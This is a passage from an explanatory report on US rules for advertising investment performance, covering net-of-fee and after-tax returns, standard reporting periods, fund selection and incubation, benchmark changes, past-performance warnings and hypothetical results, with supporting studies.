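The extract's returns and the whole portfolio's returns don't have to be on the same page. The staff suggest that putting the whole portfolio first can help satisfy the prominence condition, much as they expect companies to put GAAP measures first. For portfolios other than private funds, the whole portfolio's returns must cover one, five and ten years, but the extract's can cover a single period that the adviser clearly discloses.

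Similar conditions apply to what the staff call characteristics, such as yield, volatility, contribution to return and the Sharpe ratio, which compares a portfolio's return with its volatility. The staff did not decide which of these count as performance. They excluded total return, IRR and multiples from this part of the relief, so an adviser can't omit the net figure by calling one of them a "characteristic". This is stricter than the two-year test for company earnings, which depends on the label.

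For an ordinary case study, the relief deprives investors of little useful information. They usually can't buy just the fund's stake in Company A, and the fund's own net return gives a better idea of what its investors earned. They lose more when the extract represents a strategy that the adviser wants to sell separately. Suppose the fund's technology investments returned 15% before fees, and the adviser is raising money for a new technology fund that will charge three percentage points a year. A new investor needs to know the return after those fees, about 12%, and can't get it from the old fund's 10% and 8%.

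One respondent to the 2024 survey made this distinction and treated such figures as performance only when the firm used them to represent a strategy that clients could invest in. The staff's relief covers any group of investments, whatever the adviser's purpose. The general prohibitions still apply, and an advertisement implying that new investors would keep the full 15% could break them. But the staff would have to argue that from the circumstances of each case, whereas a missing net figure was easy to spot.

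The relief is also less secure than a change to the rule would be, because the staff's answers have no legal force and paragraph (d)(1) still requires the net figure. InvestmentNews' *SEC unveils Marketing Rule guidelines around private investments, performance reporting* (2025) reports a warning from one compliance consultancy, Iron Road Partners, that advisers might have to restructure websites and other materials that had left performance out.

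### Past fees and future fees

Even for a whole portfolio, an adviser has to choose which fees to deduct. The Marketing Rule's definition of net performance lets the adviser deduct either the fees investors actually paid or, under certain conditions, a model fee, which is an assumed charge applied to past results.

Suppose a fund earned 8% a year before fees and charged one percentage point, so its investors kept 7%. The adviser is now advertising a similar fund that will charge two points. At that fee, the old fund's investors would have kept 6%, leaving them with about $17,600 less on a $100,000 investment after ten years. The 6% figure is the better guide for someone deciding whether to pay the new fee, even though the old fund's investors kept 7%.

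When the SEC adopted the rule, it wrote in footnote 590 of its release that an adviser expecting to charge its audience more than the actual past fees "must use a model fee" reflecting the higher charge. On January 15, 2026, the staff took a softer position, saying that using actual fees does not automatically violate the general prohibitions. Whether it does depends on all the facts and circumstances, including what the advertisement discloses. Advisers may show the effect of a higher fee in various ways.

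The law firm Dechert (2026) explains that a private fund adviser will therefore not necessarily have to recalculate its old funds' performance every time it launches a more expensive one. But it cautions that disclosure might not be enough if the track record came from a seed account (one used to start a strategy) that paid no fees. With no fees to deduct, the account's "net" return would be accurate but equal to its gross return.

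The new answer saves work and preserves a record of what investors actually earned. It also makes compliance a matter of judgment, whereas anyone could check the old requirement. The adviser could avoid most of the uncertainty by showing and labeling both the 7% and the 6%.

Net returns based on model fees can understate what a large client would have kept. CFA Institute (2021) surveyed US firms that claim to follow its voluntary performance standards and found that three-quarters of those using model fees used the highest tier of their fee schedule, while a large client would often pay less. In the 2024 survey, 54% of firms mainly used model fees and 37% mainly used actual ones. An investor comparing two firms' net returns could therefore be comparing one that deducts the highest listed fee with one that deducts the average fee clients paid after negotiated discounts.

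Fees linked to results are even harder to project into future years. If a manager takes 20% of gains, investors pay two percentage points of a 10% return and no fee after a loss. The SEC's *Investment Adviser Performance-Based Compensation Modernization* (2026) proposes letting advisers charge such fees to more clients, including mutual funds under certain conditions. Funds would have to disclose these payments separately, which would help investors see whether a fee was low only because the fund had a bad year.

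### Whether "net" should include taxes

A return after fees still leaves out taxes, which can cost an investor more than the fees. In its 2001 release on after-tax returns, the SEC cited estimates that taxes took more than 2.5 percentage points a year from the average stock fund's return, ranging from zero for the most tax-efficient funds to 5.6 points for the least. Those estimates predate the 2003 cuts in US tax rates on dividends and capital gains, so they are a poor guide to the cost today. But they show that two funds with the same return after fees could leave a taxpayer with very different amounts.

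The manager's decisions cause part of this difference. When a fund sells shares at a gain, it generally passes the gain on to its investors, who owe tax on it even if they keep their fund shares. An investor can therefore owe tax for a year in which the fund lost money.

An investor's tax bill on a mutual fund depends partly on their tax rate and when they sell. The SEC therefore requires two after-tax returns in the fund's prospectus, the formal document describing the fund. One deducts tax on the fund's distributions, and the other also deducts tax on the gain from selling the fund shares.

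For example, suppose an investor puts $10,000 into a fund for a year. The fund gains $1,000, distributes $400 of it and reinvests whatever remains of the distribution after tax. With a tax rate of 20% on all gains, the investor would see:

| | Tax | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Before taxes | $0 | 10% |
| After taxes on distributions | $80 | 9.2% |
| After taxes on distributions and sale of fund shares | $200 | 8% |

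The 9.2% is a better measure of how the manager ran the fund, and the 8% of what an investor who sold would have kept. Some commenters wanted only one of the two, either to avoid confusing readers or because the investor decides whether to sell. The SEC kept both because many shareholders hold a fund only briefly.

Fund companies were divided over the proposal as a whole. Opponents argued that no standard calculation could fit every taxpayer, and that the figures would be irrelevant to people investing through tax-deferred retirement accounts. Excluding money market funds, almost 40% of individuals' fund assets were in taxable accounts, so the figures would not apply to most of the money. Some companies proposed online calculators where investors could enter their own tax rates.

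The SEC encouraged such calculators but kept the standard figures, because personal calculations often make it difficult to compare funds and not every investor would have access to a calculator. It required funds to explain that the after-tax returns don't apply to tax-deferred accounts, and it exempted prospectuses used only for those accounts. Of the 235 comment letters, 195 came from individual investors and their advocates, who overwhelmingly supported the proposal. People who write to a regulator about taxes probably care about them more than most, so their support is weak evidence that ordinary investors would use the figures.

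The after-tax rule relies on an assumption that is wrong for many readers so that they get a number they can compare. In its 2025 relief for single investments, the staff instead gave up a standard net figure because any allocation of fees would be hypothetical. One reason for the difference is that every fund has to use the same assumptions in the after-tax formula, whereas each adviser had invented its own method for dividing fees among investments.

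The SEC also kept the return before taxes in the same table, so readers can see how each deduction changes the return. A fund has to include the standard after-tax returns in its sales material only if the material already shows after-tax returns, or if it shows other performance and claims that the fund is managed to limit taxes. In most mutual fund advertisements, "net" still means after fees and sales charges but before tax.

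## Fixed reporting periods

A return after fees can still mislead if the fund chooses which years it covers. Before 1988, mutual fund advertisements had to be accurate, but funds could largely pick the period. The Los Angeles Times' *New Rules for Advertising Mutual-Fund Yields May Confuse Investors* reported that this let many funds in every category advertise themselves as top performers.

### The 1988 rules

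On January 28, 1988, the SEC voted to require stock and bond funds that advertised their performance to show their annualized total returns over the most recent one, five and ten years. Funds could still leave performance out of their advertisements. Total return counts the income from a fund's investments and the change in their prices. Annualized returns are yearly averages, so readers can compare a ten-year return with a one-year return.

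Funds that invest for income, mainly in bonds, also had to advertise a uniform yield based on the previous 30 days. Money market funds kept their existing standard seven-day yield. Yield counts only interest and dividends, so it stays positive even when a fund loses money. Suppose a bond fund's shares cost $10 in January, pay out $1.20 over the year and are worth $8.80 at the end. The yield is 12% and the total return is zero. Many investors had this experience in 1987, when rising interest rates pushed bond prices down, and some funds had been advertising only their yields.

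The yield formula went beyond GAAP's requirements. If a fund pays $110 for a bond that will repay $100, the formula deducts part of the $10 loss from the yield in each period. GAAP did not require this at the time, according to *Comment Letter on Issues Relating to Collective Investment Funds, October 2002* (2002) by the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association. The Institute argued that accounting income can be a poor basis for a yield if the accounting rules let funds choose when to record it.

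Two of the five SEC commissioners, Joseph Grundfest and Charles Cox, objected that total returns could mislead too, the Los Angeles Times reported. Interest rates had mostly fallen from 1982 to early 1986, which raised bond prices, and inexperienced investors might expect similar returns to continue. Fixed reporting periods make bond funds comparable with one another, but they don't solve this problem, because all the funds can look too good at the same time.

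### The rules today

The Securities Act of 1933 restricts advertising by anyone offering securities to the public, because Congress wanted investors to rely on the prospectus. Mutual funds sell shares continuously, so the restrictions always apply to them. Rule 482, which the SEC (2025) calls the most important of its fund advertising rules, lets funds advertise their performance under certain conditions.

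*Past Performance May Be an Illusion* (Phillips, Pukthuanthong and Rau, 2016) explains that the one-, five- and ten-year returns must run to the end of the latest calendar quarter. Funds may add other periods, but not more prominently than the standard ones. A fund too young for one of the standard periods shows its return since it began. Figures can still be almost three months old under the quarter-end requirement. Returns can change a lot in that time, as in the newspaper advertisement Carey described, where the one-year return was two months out of date.

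The standard periods did not prevent a wave of performance advertising in 1999 and 2000, when many funds had extraordinary returns. In response, the SEC's *Amendments to Investment Company Advertising Rules* (2003) required more disclosure and added a reminder to Rule 482 that the antifraud rules still apply. According to the release, investors can sue over a materially misleading Rule 482 advertisement without proving that the fund intended to deceive them or that they relied on it.

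Paragraph (d)(2) of the Marketing Rule sets the same three periods for investment advisers, who must give each one equal prominence. If a portfolio is newer than the start of a period, the adviser reports returns over the portfolio's whole life instead. The returns need only run to the most recent calendar year-end, so they can be much older than a mutual fund's. The SEC staff also allow about a month after the year-end to calculate the new figures. In the meantime, an adviser may use interim results, such as returns to the end of September.

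### Choosing the dates

Suppose a fund that started in January 2016 has this record:

| 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | –8% | 30% | 25% | 20% | –35% | –5% | 10% | 4% |

Early in 2026, someone free to choose the dates could describe it in very different ways:

| Period | Annualized return |
|---|---|
| 2019–2021 | 24.9% |
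| 2024–2025 | 7.0% |
| 2022–2025 | –8.3% |
| **One year: 2025** | **4.0%** |
| **Five years: 2021–2025** | **–3.3%** |
| **Ten years: 2016–2025** | **4.1%** |

The fund would probably prefer to quote the 24.9% return, and a competitor the –8.3%. The three returns in bold are the ones Rule 482 requires. The fund may add the 24.9%, but readers will also see that it has lost money over the past five years.

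The fund still decides when to advertise. At the start of 2022 it could have shown returns of 20% for one year, 15% a year for five years and about 13% a year since it began. A year later, after losing 35%, it could have stopped advertising its performance. Under paragraph (d)(2), an adviser with the same record could have shown the 20% for longer than the fund. In December 2022 the most recent calendar year-end was still December 2021, so the paragraph would have allowed the figure even though most of the loss might already have happened. But the general prohibitions seem likely to have applied to an omission that large.

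Standard periods also give investors little protection when a fund is very new. Dreyfus could advertise its fund's first-year gain alone because the fund had no earlier returns.

### The exemption for private funds

Private funds do not have to show the standard periods. The SEC staff's answers give no reason for this exemption, but the way many private funds work suggests one. Suppose a fund buys a company for 100 and sells it for 150 after three years. Until the sale, the company has no market price, so the fund's one-year return would depend on the manager's estimate of its value. If the manager kept the estimate at 100 and charged fees, the fund would show small losses for two years and a large gain in the third. Investors usually can't withdraw early, so the return over the fund's whole life is more useful to them than any of those three figures.

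This reasoning does not apply to every private fund. A hedge fund that holds listed shares and lets investors withdraw every quarter has the same exemption, even though it can calculate its one-, five- and ten-year returns as easily as a mutual fund can.

A private fund with the record above could choose to advertise only its return for 2019–2021. The general prohibitions would still apply, and leaving out a 35% loss that came immediately afterwards would probably violate them. It is harder to say whether a fund could start its record in 2019, after a bad year, if it had changed managers then. The standard periods would settle that question without anyone having to judge the fund's motives.

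### When a bad year drops out

Now suppose a fund loses 30% in 2020 and gains 10% in each of the next five years. Its five-year return improves sharply between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025:

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Return in the latest year | 10% | 10% |
| Five-year annualized return | 0.5% | 10% |
| Value of $10,000 invested five years earlier | $10,249 | $16,105 |

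The fund did no better in 2025 than in 2024. Its five-year return rose because the period no longer included 2020. The other four years appear in both calculations, so only the year that enters and the year that leaves can change the result:

new five-year growth = old five-year growth × (1 + newest return) / (1 + dropped return)

Here, growth is the final value divided by the starting value, so 1.025 × 1.10 / 0.70 = 1.61. The five-year return rises whenever the newest year is better than the one it replaces, even if both are losses. Phillips and colleagues give an example of a fund with successive quarterly returns of –4%, 5%, 4%, 3% and –2%. Its one-year return rises from 7.9% to 10.2% in the last quarter, even though the fund lost money that quarter.

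Showing several periods reduces the problem. If the fund had also gained 10% in each year from 2016 to 2019, its ten-year return at the end of 2025 would be only 5.1% a year. A reader who saw both figures would know that the fund had done badly more than five years ago. But if the fund keeps earning 10% a year, its ten-year return will also jump to 10% at the end of 2030.

Fund managers know when these jumps are coming. Phillips and colleagues quote a 2007 *Wall Street Journal* interview with Jerome Heppelmann, who managed the Old Mutual Focused Fund. The fund had lost heavily on a cable company in early 2002, and he said, "I'm very anxious to roll off that quarter specifically." The fund's five-year return had already risen from 2.8% a year at the end of 2005 to 6.4% a year at the end of 2006.

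### How investors respond

Phillips and colleagues tested whether investors mistake these changes for news. They used monthly data on actively managed US stock funds from 1992 to 2010. The sample averaged 1,774 funds with $1.0 trillion in 1992–1998 and 3,093 funds with $3.7 trillion in 2005–2010. Their main measure of investors' choices was the change in a fund's share of all the money in the sample:

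change in market share = a + b × (last month's return) + c × (return n months ago)

They estimated this equation 72 times, with n running from 2 to 73. A one-year return covers the last 12 months, so the month that has just dropped out is the 13th. For three- and five-year returns, it is the 37th and the 61st. If investors chase the reported figures, a bad return in one of those months should attract money now, making *c* negative. The months that drop out of two-, four- and six-year returns, which funds seldom report, provide a comparison:

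| Month dropped | Period it drops out of | Estimate of *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | One year | –0.33 |
| 25 | Two years | –0.27 |
| 37 | Three years | –0.43 |
| 49 | Four years | –0.17 |
| 61 | Five years | –0.28 |
| 73 | Six years | 0.06 |

The estimates for the one-, three- and five-year periods averaged 0.35 in size, compared with 0.145 for all 72 months. The estimate for last month's return was 0.31, so investors reacted about as strongly to an old return leaving the calculation as to a new one entering it.

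A fund's market share can rise just because its shares have gone up in value, so the researchers also measured net flows, the money investors put in minus the money they took out. A typical change (one standard deviation) in last month's return was associated with a change in net flows of 2.0% of the fund's assets. For the returns from 13, 37 and 61 months earlier, the figures were 1.7%, 2.2% and 2.7%.

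The averages make the pattern look cleaner than it is. Estimates for many other months also differed from zero, and about as many did when the researchers matched returns to funds at random. The two-year estimate (–0.27) is almost as large as the five-year one (–0.28), though hardly anyone reports two-year returns. When net flows are used, the two-year estimate almost equals the one-year estimate as well. After the researchers controlled for fund size, fees, Morningstar ratings and other characteristics, the one- and three-year estimates stood out from the average, but the five-year estimate no longer did. The results also varied between parts of the sample, which makes sense because a market crash drops out of the one-, three- and five-year returns at different times.

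The reaction was weaker for large funds and for funds from large families, which investors can learn about in other ways. Institutional investors were at least as prone to it as individuals. Phillips and colleagues take this as a sign that investors understand how the returns work but don't pay attention.

### Advertising and fees

For 2005–2010, the researchers added data on print advertising, including 2,355 different magazine advertisements. Of the money companies spent advertising specific funds in magazines, 39% went to advertisements that gave returns over stated periods. Spending on those advertisements fell from $28.5 million in 2005 to $1.6 million in 2009, after the financial crisis. The rules dictate which periods an advertisement must cover, but a fund with bad returns can choose not to advertise them.

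Funds spent more on such advertisements after their one-, three- and five-year returns had risen. The researchers also sorted cases by the return for the year that had just dropped out of the three-year figure. In the quarter of cases with the lowest dropped returns, the link between returns and advertising was about four times as strong as in the quarter with the highest (0.29 compared with 0.07). Funds therefore appear to advertise most readily when an old loss has dropped out of the reported return. A campaign takes time to prepare, and managers can foresee this kind of improvement years ahead. Investors also reacted more strongly to dropped returns at funds that had advertised their returns.

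Funds charged higher fees when their investors were more sensitive to old returns dropping out of the reporting period. A one-standard-deviation increase in fund-specific sensitivity was associated with 10.5% higher fees, or about 1.1% of assets instead of 1%. The study's headline figure of 20% combines this with an equal increase in sensitivity among all funds of the same type.

Funds usually need shareholders' consent to raise their contractual fees, but many voluntarily waive part of the fee when performance is poor and can withdraw the waiver later. Phillips and colleagues found that waivers shrank as reported returns rose, and shrank more when the year that had dropped out was bad. The relationship, averaged over the three reported returns, was 0.30 where the dropped years were worst and 0.17 where they were best. Existing investors then paid more for the same fund. New investors also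 paid the higher fee, but the researchers could not tell whether they would otherwise have bought something better. Funds that attracted money this way performed no differently from others after controlling for fees, size and trading.

### What the study says about standard periods

The study began four years after the 1988 rules, so it cannot show whether investors made better decisions before them. Without fixed periods, the fund that lost 30% in 2020 could have left out the loss at once by starting its advertised record in 2021. Under Rule 482, the loss stays in the fund's five-year return for five years and in its ten-year return for ten, and the same periods apply to every fund.

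The evidence also doesn't show that Rule 482 caused the whole reaction. The largest estimate is for the three-year return, which the rule does not require. Funds show it by custom, perhaps because rating firms such as Morningstar use it. When a fund updates its returns each quarter, three months drop out together, so investors who saw only those updates should react to months 13 to 17, depending on when they invested. But the estimates for months 15 to 17 are positive, which suggests that many investors were following monthly figures from rating firms or websites rather than the quarter-end returns in advertisements.

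The advertising results have a similar limitation. If funds advertise more just after a bad year drops out, some new investors may be responding to the campaign rather than to the improved return. Either way, the fund benefits from a change that gives investors no new information about it. The study is good evidence that readers misinterpret *changes* in standard returns, but it gives little reason to stop using standard returns to compare funds on the same date.

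### Rolling and year-by-year returns

One possible fix is a rolling series, which shows the five-year return at the end of each year. If the fund with the 30% loss had gained 10% in every earlier year, its five-year return would have been 10% at the end of 2019, 0.5% at the end of each of the next five years, and 10% again at the end of 2025. Readers would see the jump, but they might conclude that the fund had done badly for five years and then recovered, when it had actually had only one bad year.

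A list of yearly returns avoids this: –30%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%. It shows that the latest year was no better than the one before. It also shows how much returns vary, and in 2002 the Investment Company Institute described such a list as a better guide to risk than any single number. US fund prospectuses already included yearly returns by then.

Commodity trading programs, which invest clients' money in futures, have to disclose more. According to the copy of the federal rules on CustomsMobile, they disclose their returns for each of the last five calendar years and the current year to date, along with the worst fall from a peak over that time. The 30% loss would eventually drop out of this list too. The other years' returns would stay the same, so the fund would not seem to have improved, but new readers would no longer learn about the loss. A ten-year list would show the loss for longer.

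Yearly returns take up more space than three numbers and are hard to read out in a broadcast. Readers could also focus on the best year. Investors could already find yearly returns in the prospectus for most of the period that Phillips and colleagues studied, so publishing them there was evidently not enough. They would probably have to appear in the advertisement itself, but the study did not test whether that would change investors' decisions.

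A shorter alternative would explain the change directly, much as a reconciliation explains the difference between two earnings figures:

> **Five-year return: 10% a year. One year ago: 0.5%. The increase is due to a 30% loss in 2020 that is no longer included.**

A fixed formula could generate this line whenever the dropped year accounted for most of the change, so the fund would not choose when to include it.

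## Choosing which fund, benchmark or simulation to advertise

A fund company can calculate a return by the SEC's formula, deduct every fee, show all the standard periods and still give investors a false idea of its managers' ability. Large companies run dozens of funds, and Rule 482 does not tell them which ones to advertise. They also choose which market index to print beside the return. Investment advisers can also advertise results that nobody actually earned, such as simulations.

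### Twenty funds without skill

Suppose a company starts twenty stock funds whose managers have no skill. Each year, chance puts each fund's return above or below the market's, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. After five years, the twenty funds will on average have matched the market, ignoring fees, but the best of them will probably have beaten it by about four points a year. If the market returned 8% a year, the company can advertise a fund that returned about 12% a year.

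The expected lead of the best fund grows with the number of funds the company starts:

| Funds started | Expected lead of the best fund, per year over five years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 2.6 points |
| 20 | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 7.2 points |

There is also a 47% chance that at least one of the twenty funds beats the market in all five years, compared with 3% for a single fund. These figures assume that the funds' results are independent. Funds from one company often hold many of the same shares, which would make the lead smaller.

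The advertisement for the best fund can meet every requirement of Rule 482. Its expected lead over the market next year is still zero.

### The funds that companies advertise

Fund companies might advertise past winners because they expect them to keep doing well, or simply to bring in money. *Truth in Mutual Fund Advertising* (Jain and Wu, 2000) tested these explanations on 294 funds advertised in *Barron's* or *Money* magazine. In the year before the advertisements, the funds had beaten others with the same investment objective by almost 6% on average, according to *Selling the Outlier* (Taha, 2015). They had beaten the S&P 500 by only about 2%, so the size of their lead depended heavily on the benchmark.

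The funds stopped outperforming after they were advertised, but they still attracted significantly more money than a control group. This supports the second explanation, although the advertisements may not account for all the extra money, because a company may also promote an advertised fund in other ways.

*Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Koehler and Mercer, 2009) compared funds advertised in *BusinessWeek* and *Fortune* with the same company's other funds. Among all the company's stock funds, the median advertised fund was at the 79th percentile for its one-year return and the 88th for both its five- and ten-year returns. Among those with the same objective, it was at the 80th percentile over one year and the 100th over the two longer periods. A company may have only a few funds with one objective, which makes ranking first among them less impressive. But the rankings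 show that fixed periods offer little protection against companies choosing which funds to advertise based on their returns, because a company with many funds can usually find one that looks good over all three periods.

### How readers respond to a selected result

Selection would do no harm if readers allowed for it. Koehler and Mercer showed people an advertisement for two funds from an imaginary company, both of which had beaten the S&P 500 by several percentage points a year. One version said the company ran only those two funds. Another left out the number of funds, as real advertisements do, and a third described the two as "2 of 30 funds". Participants then rated the company and said how willing they would be to invest in a new fund it was launching.

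People who were not told how many funds the company had responded as if it had only two. Those who were told that the advertised funds were 2 of 30 discounted the returns heavily, and in one experiment they were no more willing to invest than people whose advertisement showed no returns. Financial professionals made the same mistake as novices when the advertisement did not mention the other funds.

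The researchers repeated the test with Fidelity, a company most participants would have known. All but one agreed that Fidelity probably chose better-than-average funds to advertise, and 77% volunteered that it advertised its best performers. Yet participants were more willing to invest when the advertisement did not remind them that Fidelity had 30 growth funds. Those who did not see the reminder did not think Fidelity had fewer funds, so the reminder led people to apply what they already knew rather than correcting their estimate.

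This suggests a simple rule requiring every performance advertisement to state how many funds the company runs. A regulator could check the number by counting the funds. The rule would not protect everyone, because the reminder made no significant difference to participants with below-median skill in statistical reasoning. As Taha points out, readers would also still not know how far to discount the advertised result.

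### Funds that begin in private

A company that advertises one of its twenty funds leaves the other nineteen on public view, but incubation lets it hide the funds it doesn't choose. The company starts several funds with its own or insiders' money, then later opens some to the public and closes others. *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5%, adjusted for risk. When they opened to the public, they attracted more money than other new funds, but their performance lead then disappeared.

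UVA Darden's *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns* describes a firm that incubated about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. The firm publicized that fund heavily and investors put more than $2 billion into it, but its performance as a public fund was mediocre.

Under Rule 482, a fund's record starts on the date its registration takes effect. A company can therefore register a fund at its creation, say nothing about it for three years, and then advertise the full three-year record if it is good. Investors have no reason to ask about the funds that failed, because they never heard of them.

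Incubated funds can look good because of subsidies as well as luck. According to the law review article *Star Creation*, some companies subsidize these funds in ways that end once the public can invest. Van Kampen's small fund had a similar temporary advantage from its hot offerings.

Companies do not always release the winners, however. *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?* (Shirley and Stark, 2016) confirmed that incubated funds did better than others on average, by up to 3.41% a year, but found that many of the funds companies released had underperformed. These tended to have investment objectives that were attracting a lot of money, so a company may open a fund because investors want that type, whatever its record. Though not every incubated fund was a lucky winner, Evans's average still shows how cautious investors should be about an incubated fund's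 early returns.

### Changing the benchmark afterwards

The SEC requires mutual funds to compare their returns with a market index. Suppose a fund has returned 7% a year for ten years, while its index returned 8%. If the fund switches to an index that returned 6%, it will appear to have beaten the market by one percentage point a year instead of trailing it by one. It must show the old index for only one year after the switch.

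*Moving the Goalposts?* (Mullally and Rossi, 2025) examines how funds have used this freedom. Mullally and Rossi's earlier summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance*, reports that 1,050 of 2,870 funds changed their benchmarks at least once between 2006 and 2018, making an average of 2.27 changes each. The indexes these funds added had lower past returns than their existing ones over every standard period: 0.83% lower over one year, 2.39% over five and 4.81% over ten.

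Two findings suggest that many funds changed indexes to look better. The gap was even wider when the researchers compared the added indexes with the ones that best matched each fund's actual strategy. So the gap doesn't seem to come from innocent changes, such as a fund switching to an index of small companies because it now invests in them instead of large ones. Funds with high fees, poor past returns or sales through brokers were also more likely to make changes.

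Over the five years after changing their benchmarks, these funds attracted $70 million more than funds that had kept theirs. It is unclear how much of this money came because of the change, since a fund trying to recover from poor results may also advertise more or pay brokers more to sell it.

Mullally and Rossi propose that funds compare past returns only with the index they were using at the time. The fund in the example could adopt the 6% index for future years, but its record so far would still trail the 8% index. After five more years, its ten-year comparison would use five years of each index. The fund could still change its strategy, and nobody would have to judge its motives for changing the index.

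In 2022 the SEC instead narrowed the choice of index. It defined an appropriate broad-based index as one that represents the overall applicable domestic or international stock or bond market. A technology fund can therefore no longer use a technology index as its only benchmark. It must show an index of the whole stock market and may add the narrower one. Since indexes of the whole US stock market have similar returns, a fund gains little by switching between them.

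However, a whole-market index is often a poor test of a specialist manager. In a year when technology shares rise 40% and the market rises 20%, a technology fund that gains 30% will appear to have done well despite trailing its sector. Adding a technology index would show this, but the fund chooses whether to include an additional index and which one. Mullally and Rossi's proposal could apply to that index too.

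### The "past performance" warning

Rule 482 requires performance advertisements to warn that past performance does not guarantee future results. Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, tested whether the warning affects people's decisions. Participants read an advertisement, modeled on a real one from *Money*, for an imaginary fund that had outperformed its peers. Those who saw the SEC's warning expected returns just as high as those who saw no warning, and were just as likely to invest.

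A stronger warning worked much better. It began, "Do not expect the fund's quoted past performance to continue in the future," and explained that strong returns are often a matter of chance. But the participants were students. Financial Advisor's *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading* also reports that the researchers thought the experiment probably overstated the effect of warnings, because someone flipping through a magazine reads less carefully.

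The standard warning may fail because readers already know that returns are not guaranteed. *Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, 2021) found evidence for this. In the study, 167 people chose between two imaginary funds with the same average return, one with steadily rising quarterly returns and one with no pattern. The longer the rising record, the more people preferred that fund, with or without the warning. Of those who saw the warning, 81% recognized it afterwards, so most had not overlooked it. On a nine-point scale, participants gave an average rating of 7.0 to the interpretation that past performance is "a helpful but uncertain indicator" and 4.3 to the interpretation that it is completely irrelevant.

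In a second experiment, with 120 people and a single fund, Johnson and colleagues varied the wording and position of the warning. Only a much stronger warning, which claimed that mutual funds "cannot perform any better than luck", reduced people's intention to buy, and the effect was only just statistically significant. Moving the warning from the bottom of the advertisement to the top made no difference. Evidently, making a warning more prominent does not help when readers have already seen and accepted it but interpret it too mildly.

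The strongest wording is also not quite accurate. Funds with low costs generally keep them low, as Taha notes, and over time this gives them higher returns. A reader who believed that past performance was irrelevant might ignore a bad record caused by high fees. The text that Mercer and colleagues tested is safer because it addresses only funds that have outperformed.

### Showing the whole group

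Another approach is to make the presenter report all similar results together. The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), a voluntary code that CFA Institute maintains, do this with composites. A composite combines the returns of all the accounts a firm manages under the same strategy. The firm must put every fee-paying account over which it has investment discretion into at least one composite, and the results of closed accounts stay in the composite's record.

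If the firm with twenty unskilled funds ran them all under one strategy, its composite would roughly match the market before fees, and closing the nineteen weaker funds would not improve that past record. But the firm decides what counts as a strategy. It could describe the best-performing fund as "US growth with a focus on health care" and give it its own composite. GIPS limits this by requiring firms to give prospective clients a list of their composites on request, so an investor who asked would learn that there were twenty.

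The Marketing Rule has a similar requirement for related performance, meaning the results of other portfolios with substantially similar policies, objectives and strategies. An adviser who advertises these results can leave out some of the portfolios only if doing so does not make the results materially higher. Neither this rule nor GIPS requires a mutual fund company to mention its weaker funds when it advertises its best one.

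Showing the typical result beside the best one may not fully correct the impression the best one gives. Taha describes an experiment for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, in which people read testimonials from users who had lost 24 to 36 pounds on a diet program. Of these readers, 67% thought new users could expect to lose at least 20 pounds. When the advertisement added that the average user lost about 10 pounds, 46% still thought new users could expect to lose at least 20.

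An advertiser could also state how unusual its result is, for example "1 of our 20 funds did this well". Sellers of business opportunities already have to give the number and percentage of buyers who earned at least the amount the seller claims. Such figures are more informative than an average, but many people struggle with proportions. Taha cites a study of highly educated adults in which only 15% to 21% of each group correctly answered three simple questions about chances and percentages.

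Taha concludes that regulators should seriously consider banning advertisements of unusually good results. A ban would stop companies from presenting luck as skill, and investors could still look up returns in the prospectus. But someone would have to decide what counts as unusual, and a company with one consistently good fund could not advertise its main achievement. Disclosing the count seems worth trying first, because in the "2 of 30" experiments one short line stating it removed most or all of the effect for many readers.

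### Simulated results

Under the Marketing Rule, hypothetical performance is a result that none of the adviser's actual portfolios achieved. It includes the returns of model portfolios, projections, target returns and backtests, which apply a strategy to market data from before anyone used the strategy. Dechert's *Take Two* (2026) explains that advisers usually also treat a record as hypothetical if it combines real investments from several funds, such as all their health care deals.

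A backtest makes selection much easier. Starting 1,000 funds would be very expensive, but a computer can quickly test 1,000 trading rules on the past five years of prices. Under the assumptions in the earlier table, the best of 1,000 worthless rules would beat the market by about seven points a year. A developer who tests many versions of an AI model and publishes only the best score benefits from the same selection effect.

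The Marketing Rule allows hypothetical performance on three conditions. The adviser needs policies designed to ensure that the results are relevant to the likely financial situation and investment objectives of the intended audience. It has to give that audience enough information to understand the criteria and assumptions behind the results. It also has to explain the risks and limitations of relying on the results, although it only has to offer this explanation to private fund investors.

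Hypothetical results do not have to cover one, five and ten years. The SEC generally excluded one-on-one communications from the rule's definition of an advertisement, but it included those that contain hypothetical results, unless the investor asked for the results without prompting or is investing in a private fund.

These conditions depend more on the audience than on the calculation. A pension fund's analysts can ask how many strategies the adviser tested and rerun the backtest on other years. Most individual investors cannot, and the experiments on warnings give little reason to think that a paragraph about limitations would protect them. The rule's text does not specifically require advisers to disclose how many strategies they tried, which is the fact a reader most needs to judge a backtest.

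The SEC's 2023 case against the investment adviser Titan shows how far a simulated figure can go. Titan advertised an "annualized" return of about 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy, on the assumption that its results from the first three weeks would continue all year. A gain of 21.2% in three weeks is enough to produce that figure:

1.212^(52/3) ≈ 28

An investor who started with $10,000 would supposedly have about $280,000 after a year, a return of about 2,700%. If the measured period had run three weeks longer with no further gain, the same method would have given about 430%. Three flat weeks would have cut the figure by more than four-fifths, so it is useless as a forecast.

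The SEC found that Titan's advertisement was misleading and that the firm had not adopted the required policies for hypothetical performance. A simpler rule, the GIPS ban on annualizing returns for periods shorter than a year, could have prevented the problem. Titan would have had to advertise a three-week gain, which readers could have put in perspective much more easily.

### The proposal to let brokers show projections

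Brokers face stricter rules than advisers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees brokers, generally prohibits projections and target returns in their communications with the public. A private fund manager can therefore include a target return in its own marketing, but has to remove it from the version a broker distributes.

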